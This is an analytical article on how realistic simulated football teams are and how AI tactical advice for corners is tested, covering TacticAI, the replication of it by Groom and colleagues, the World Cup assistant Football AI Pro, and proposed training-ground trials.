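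Pitch control is an even weaker test of how closely simulated teams resemble professional ones. Radke and Tilbury show it for a single moment. The calculation needs only positions, velocities and assumptions about movement, so it would produce a plausible map even for 22 players placed on the pitch at random.

The dataset still has uses. In the University of Waterloo's account, Radke says that the simulated players "might not exactly play like Lionel Messi" but that the data still help researchers develop tools. An analyst can use the data to find errors in code before paying for real data. Someone with the simulator can also test a method for assigning credit by replaying a situation without one player and checking whether the method predicted the difference. A method that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable on real matches, but passing does not guarantee that it will be.

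### Training on professional demonstrations

One way to make agents more realistic is to reward them for winning while also training them to copy real players. Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations*, do this by minimising

error in predicted reward + *λ*₁ × error in copying actions + *λ*₂ × penalty on large network weights

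where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the importance of each part. The copying error is large when the agent gives a low value to the action that the professional chose.

Choosing which professional action to copy at each moment is difficult. If simulated players run more slowly than real ones, a pass that came after two seconds in the match may belong after three in the simulator. Fujii and colleagues therefore use dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to align it with another. The agent then copies the action from the best-matching moment rather than from the same clock time.

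They used 1,385 attacking sequences from 54 J1 League matches and built their own simple simulator. In one task, two attackers faced two defenders, and in the other, four attackers faced eight. A goal earned 10 points. The table gives results after 500,000 training steps, where a lower distance means that the simulated paths were closer to the real ones:

| Training method | 2 v 2: reward | 2 v 2: distance | 4 v 8: reward | 4 v 8: distance |
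|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.40 | 2.69 | 0.16 | 3.24 |
| Reward and copying | 8.00 | 2.25 | 6.00 | 3.27 |
| Reward and copying, with time warping | 8.00 | 2.25 | 6.00 | 3.30 |

Copying clearly helped the attackers score, but in the larger task they moved no more like real players than agents trained on reward alone did. Time warping, the new part of the method, made no useful difference in either football task, though it had helped slightly in an earlier test in which two predators chased a prey.

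In the real two-against-two attack that Fujii and colleagues describe, one player passed while moving toward the goal. The trained agents learned to pass and shoot but not to make that run. This kind of movement around the ball matters most for studying coordination. Each trained model was also tested in only five situations, so a reward of 8.00 may mean just four goals.

More recent work has not closed the gap. In the TacSIm benchmark of imitated Premier League attacks, CoDAIL scored even lower on a grid with 1-metre cells than on one with 7-metre cells. Wen and colleagues found that its similarity to the real play on the finer grid fell from 27% over three seconds to 6% over ten. Part of the decline may be because the models were trained to predict only one second ahead. The scores cover only the ball, so they don't show whether the players' movements were any better.

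### A fuller check at set pieces

*Monte Carlo Pass Search for Setpieces* (Kang, 2026) tested simulated players in more ways than the earlier studies did. Its simulator learns from match data instead of rewards and plays out corners and free kicks until the first touch. Kang used 249 deliveries from 30 Serie A matches and tested each model on matches it had not trained on.

Kang tested how players respond when the ball lands away from the point predicted from the scene at the kick. For every metre between the predicted and actual landing points, real attackers moved about 5 centimetres and real defenders about 8 by the time the ball came down. The simulated players moved by almost the same amounts.

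This is close to the test that deflections would allow in open play, but Kang adjusted the simulator to reproduce these responses, so the match is not independent evidence of realism. The attackers may also have known where the taker meant to aim, in which case some of their movement was planned and not a reaction to the ball.

Another test revealed a fault that measuring accuracy step by step had missed. In the first 1.6 seconds after the kick, real players near the landing point moved 0.61 metres closer to it. A model that predicted only each player's next short movement brought them just 0.02 metres closer, because small random errors kept interrupting their runs. The figure rose to 0.56 metres when Kang gave the simulator each player's true destination, which it would have to estimate in a real application.

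Simulated defenders marked attackers realistically at first, but more loosely than real defenders by the time the ball came down. When the simulator placed the defenders for the kick, 24.2% of attackers in the penalty area had a defender within a metre, against 24.0% in the real data. When the ball came down, 33% to 37% of simulated attackers near it were unmarked, compared with 24.5% of real ones.

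Simulated attackers and defenders were both too passive, but the overall results would not have shown this because the two errors nearly cancelled out. The 249 deliveries totalled 7.7 to 8.2 expected goals in simulation, fairly close to the 8.59 from the real plays. Yet real attackers' runs were worth 0.011 expected goals more per set piece than simulated runs, and real defenders' movements prevented 0.009 more.

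### What a convincing comparison would include

Realistic scores are therefore necessary but far from sufficient. Researchers should also compare how simulated and real teams respond to the same disruption. One such disruption could be a sending-off, since López Peña and Touchette interpret betweenness partly as a measure of how much a team would suffer without a player. Researchers could remove a midfielder from a simulated team and check whether its passing and shape change as real teams' do after a red card. They would need to match the score and the time remaining, because both affect how a team with ten players chooses to play.

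For off-ball movement, researchers could compare how long before a pass the receiver starts to run, how often a defender follows a decoy, and how many attackers enter the penalty area for a cross. These statistics should come from new matches and from behaviour that nobody used to tune the simulator.

Joint statistics are needed here, as in forecasting, because two simulated attackers might each run to the near post as often as real ones but go there together much more often. Researchers can check that a joint statistic detects this by assembling false teams from players' movements in different real attacks. If the statistic does not differ between these teams and real ones, it is not measuring coordination.

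Researchers also need to know how much real teams differ from one another. A simulated team would be realistic on that measure if it differed from Kashima Antlers no more than Yokohama F. Marinos does, and clearly unrealistic if the difference were several times larger. TiZero would suit this comparison better than Scott and colleagues' agents, because each of its ten outfield players chooses its own actions.

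## Testing tactical advice with coaches

Researchers can also test an idea about coordination by giving it to a real team as advice. The best-known system for this is TacticAI, which Google DeepMind and Liverpool FC developed to analyse corner kicks. Wang, Veličković and colleagues (2024) report in *TacticAI* that experts at Liverpool favoured its suggestions in 45 of 50 cases. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such advice improves results on the field.

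### Why corners?

Wang and colleagues chose corners because a match has about ten of them, the ball always starts in the same place, and the attackers have an immediate chance to score. Teams also plan their corner routines before the match. *A Machine Learning Framework for Off Ball Defensive Role and Performance Evaluation* (Groom, Belo and colleagues, 2026) reports that corners led to 11% of Premier League goals in 2024/25, and *Maximising the Set-Piece Return* (Groom, Groom and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 16% for 2025/26.

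A soccer corner restarts play after a stoppage, much as a pitch does in baseball. But players at a corner can stand anywhere, unlike runners on bases, so a model still has to learn which set-ups are similar.

A corner also has no fixed end, because the defenders may win the ball and counterattack. TacticAI avoids this problem by predicting only who touches the ball first and whether the attackers shoot with their next touch. An attacking set-up that produced more shots but also more counterattacks would therefore look like an improvement.

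### Players as a graph

TacticAI uses one frame of tracking data, from the moment a corner kick is taken. It represents the frame as a graph with 22 points, one for each player, and a link between every pair. Each point holds the player's position, velocity, height and weight, and whether the player is taking the corner. Each link records whether the two players are teammates or opponents. The graph does not include the ball's flight.

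A neural network then updates each player's description using everyone else's. In simplified form,

*h*ᵢ′ = *φ*(*h*ᵢ, Σ *a*ᵢⱼ *ψ*(*h*ⱼ))

where *h*ᵢ is the list of numbers describing player *i*, and *φ* and *ψ* are functions that the network learns. The weights *a*ᵢⱼ add up to 1 and determine how much each player *j* affects the new description of player *i*. After several updates, an attacker's description can reflect not only that a defender is close but also that the defender has someone else to mark.

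TacticAI also assumes that a corner and its mirror image are equivalent. It processes four versions of each corner: the original, one flipped left to right, one flipped end to end, and one flipped both ways. The network passes information between the versions during the updates, then averages them to predict receivers and shots. It therefore doesn't have to learn the symmetry from data, which helps because a league plays only a few hundred matches a year.

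### Predicting receivers and shots

Liverpool supplied data on 9,693 Premier League corners from the 2020–21 season up to January 2023. Wang and colleagues dropped 2,517 because of missing data, trained TacticAI on 80% of the remaining 7,176 and tested it on the rest. The first player to touch the ball was among TacticAI's three most likely receivers in 78.2% of test corners, compared with about 14% for three random guesses.

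In the 2023 preprint, Wang, Veličković and colleagues compare several designs:

| Design | Receiver among the top three |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network, without a graph | 36.4% |
| Each player considered separately | 71.3% |
| Graph of players | 74.8% |
| Graph of players with symmetry | 78.2% |

Linking the players in a graph made the model only 3.5 percentage points more accurate than considering each player separately. Much of the information useful for the prediction is probably in each player's own position and movement, such as whether a tall attacker is running toward the goal. The 78.2% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well TacticAI models coordination between players.

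To predict shots, TacticAI considers every possible receiver in turn:

P(shot) = Σ P(player *i* receives) × P(shot if player *i* receives)

Suppose one attacker has a 40% chance of receiving the ball and would shoot half the time, another has a 20% chance and would shoot 30% of the time, and there is no shot if neither receives it. The chance of a shot is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 26%. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed shots and false alarms. Predicting shots directly scored 0.52, and the two-step method with symmetry scored 0.71. Since 24% of the corners led to a shot, a program that always predicted a shot would score about 0.39.

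Groom, Belo and colleagues, some of whom work for Nottingham Forest, later tried to reproduce the receiver result by rebuilding the model and training it on four Premier League seasons. Their version was much less accurate, with the right player in its top three only 47.4% of the time. The two groups may have defined the moment of the kick differently, which could explain the gap because prediction is harder from an earlier frame. Groom and colleagues checked hundreds of their corners against video and found no systematic error. Liverpool's data are private, so outsiders cannot easily test this explanation.

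Groom and colleagues also question the symmetry assumption, because most players are right-footed and clubs choose corner takers partly by foot. Their own model, which did not build in the symmetry, reached 48.1%. The small difference is weak evidence against the assumption, because their model had extra layers and they had flipped its data so that every corner came from the same side, which also treats mirror images as equivalent.

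### Proposing changes

To suggest new positions, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the players' positions and velocities, given whether the corner led to a shot. An analyst can then enter a corner that led to a shot, specify "no shot" instead, and have the network generate new positions for the defenders while the attackers stay where they were.

For 100 corners that led to shots, TacticAI's defensive changes reduced the average predicted chance of a shot from 75% to 69%. For corners without a shot, its attacking changes raised that chance from 18% to 31%. These figures come from TacticAI's own shot predictor, so they show that two parts of the system agree, not how many shots real teams would face or take.

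The network also learns only which positions tend to occur with an outcome. If good defenders stand in certain places and also win more headers, it may recommend those places even if weaker defenders would gain nothing by standing there.

### The expert study

Wang and colleagues asked three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant, all from Liverpool, to judge TacticAI's output. The experts first looked at 50 corners, some real and some altered by TacticAI, and often could not tell which were which. One expert counted any set-up that could plausibly have happened as real, even if the tactics were poor, so TacticAI could pass this test without giving good advice.

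For the main test, the experts compared 50 real corners with versions in which TacticAI had moved the defenders, and rated each change as better (+1), worse (−1) or no different (0). The average rating was 0.7, and most of the experts favoured TacticAI's version in 45 cases (90%). With only 50 corners, the 95% confidence interval for this percentage is wide, at about 78% to 97%. This interval does not account for the possibility that experts at other clubs would disagree.

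The study was partly blinded. According to the preprint, the experts did not know the teams or players, or the details of the tasks beforehand. The researchers told them that the left-hand picture was the reference and the right-hand one the adjustment, but swapped the two in a random subset of pairs. An expert who always favoured the picture labelled as the adjustment would therefore sometimes have chosen the real corner.

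The comparison was still fairly easy to win, because the real pictures showed where defenders ended up, including any who had forgotten their instructions, rather than the best plan a coach could devise. The experts thought the system would be most useful for spotting players who weren't following instructions. They did not rate the usefulness of any attacking suggestions.

Experts may also find it hard to judge a corner from a still picture. Groom and colleagues showed eight Nottingham Forest analysts 30 corners, with arrows for the players' velocities, and asked each to name the three most likely receivers. The actual receiver was among the three 23.75% of the time. The 79% that Wang and colleagues report for receivers in their expert study measures how often TacticAI's top three included someone the expert had named, not how often either was right. These results are a reason not to treat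 expert preference as a forecast, though an analyst who cannot predict the receiver might still recognise an unmarked attacker.

### Later work on corners

In June 2026, Groom, Groom and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for attacking set-ups that might not appear in past matches. Their program moves one attacker at a time, by up to 2 metres in each direction, and earns a reward when a fitted model predicts a higher chance of a shot from the first touch. They trained it on the earlier part of 3,223 Premier League corners and tested it on the last 645. It raised the predicted chance in over 99% of the test corners, by an average of 6.8 percentage points. For a team with five corners a match, that would be about one extra shot every three matches.

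The defenders stay frozen throughout. The program often moves attackers away from their markers and then has them run at speed into the space they left. This may be good advice, but an attacker who moves 2 metres away from a frozen defender is automatically freer, while a real marker could follow. The same model supplied the rewards and the test scores, so the program may partly have learned to exploit that model's errors. Groom and colleagues plan to add defenders who react.

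Their January paper also includes a tool for judging defenders at corners. It infers whether each defender is marking an opponent or guarding a zone, then uses a form of ghosting to compare the defender's position with typical positions for marking nearby attackers. Coaches and analysts at a professional club helped validate the tool, but the paper does not report testing whether using it improved the team's defending.

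### Football AI Pro at the World Cup

Many more teams have used Football AI Pro, an assistant that FIFA and the computer company Lenovo built for the 2026 men's World Cup. FIFA presented it as a way to help teams compete on more equal terms, since access to sophisticated analysis often depends on money. Analysts and coaches can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it answers from event data, tracking data and video. FIFA's *New innovations developed with Technology Partner Lenovo shine* (2026) reports that all 48 teams used it, in a total of 15 languages.

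World Cup teams could use the AI tool before and after matches but not during play, according to Axios' *The World Cup's AI assist* (2026). In July 2026, Major League Baseball also banned chatbots on league-issued iPads during games, after some teams used AI for coaching decisions.

The project's leader told Liu Jia (*这届世界杯，AI成了第49支参赛队？*, 2026) that the heaviest users asked dozens of questions per match, sometimes a hundred or more. One team that had lost its first match badly asked 15 to 20 follow-up questions. The assistant examined the team's formation, then its passing and the positions of its full-backs, and identified a gap in the defence. The article does not report whether the team changed anything or defended better afterwards.

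No published evaluation seems to have measured the assistant's effect on play. This would have been difficult at the tournament because every team had access to the assistant. Comparing heavy and light users could mislead, since a team may ask more questions because it is playing badly. If the assistant helped every team equally, match results might not change.

The evidence for these systems therefore covers different outcomes:

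| Outcome | TacticAI | The June 2026 corner program | Football AI Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice looks plausible | Experts often mistook it for real play | Movement limits, but no expert test | No published test |
| Experts prefer it | In 45 of 50 defensive cases | No test | No published test |
| Teams adopt it | No reported use in matches | No reported use in matches | All 48 teams used the tool |
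| Results improve | No test | No test | No published test |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Experts may prefer a set-up that players cannot carry out under pressure, and a club may adopt a tool because it saves time or rivals have it. Teams can also use Football AI Pro without following its advice.

### A trial on the training ground

A club could test advice on defending corners with two coaches, each in charge of two academy squads. Both coaches would plan a defence against each of the same 24 attacking routines, then spend ten minutes revising each plan. The first coach would see the system's suggestions for 12 routines chosen at random, and the second coach would see them for the other 12. The squads would therefore defend against every routine both with and without the system's help, and both coaches would spend the same time on every plan.

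Neither the attackers nor the people who count shots from the video should know which kind of plan the defenders are using. Suppose 24% of corners normally lead to a shot, as in TacticAI's data, and the advice reduces this to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the club would need about 720 corners with each kind of plan. At 30 corners a session, each squad would need 12 sessions. The true number would be somewhat higher, because repeated attempts by the same players are not independent.

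The club could also test whether the advice depends on coordination. In some sessions, only half the defenders would take up their suggested positions, and in others only the other half would. If moving all the defenders prevented more shots than the total prevented by moving each half separately, the new positions would be more valuable in combination.

Finally, the attackers could watch video of the defence and change their routines. If the advantage then disappeared, the advice had worked mainly by surprising them. Even a lasting advantage might not carry over to matches, where opponents are less familiar and players challenge harder for the ball.

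### Why matches are harder

Goals are too rare for one club to run the same trial in matches. If matches average 2.7 goals and corners account for 11% to 16% of them, only about 3% or 4% of corners lead to a goal. To detect a fall from 4% to 3%, a club would need about 5,300 corners with the advice and as many without it. A team that defends five corners a match would need about 56 seasons to face that many. Counting shots instead of goals would reduce this to about eight seasons, but the players and coaches would change in that time.

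In about three seasons, a whole league could collect enough corners to study goals, but clubs would have to share their plans and follow the advice only when randomly assigned to. A coach trying to avoid relegation is unlikely to agree to defend a corner using the plan that seems worse.

Opponents also study earlier matches, so if they see a new defence in one match, they may attack differently in the next, even when the team has gone back to its old set-up. The advice would then affect the corners meant for comparison. Randomising whole seasons would reduce this problem but leave far fewer units to compare. Randomising single corners would show how well the defence works when opponents see it half the time. It might work less well if the team used it at every corner, just as a penalty taker might score less often by always shooting to the same side.
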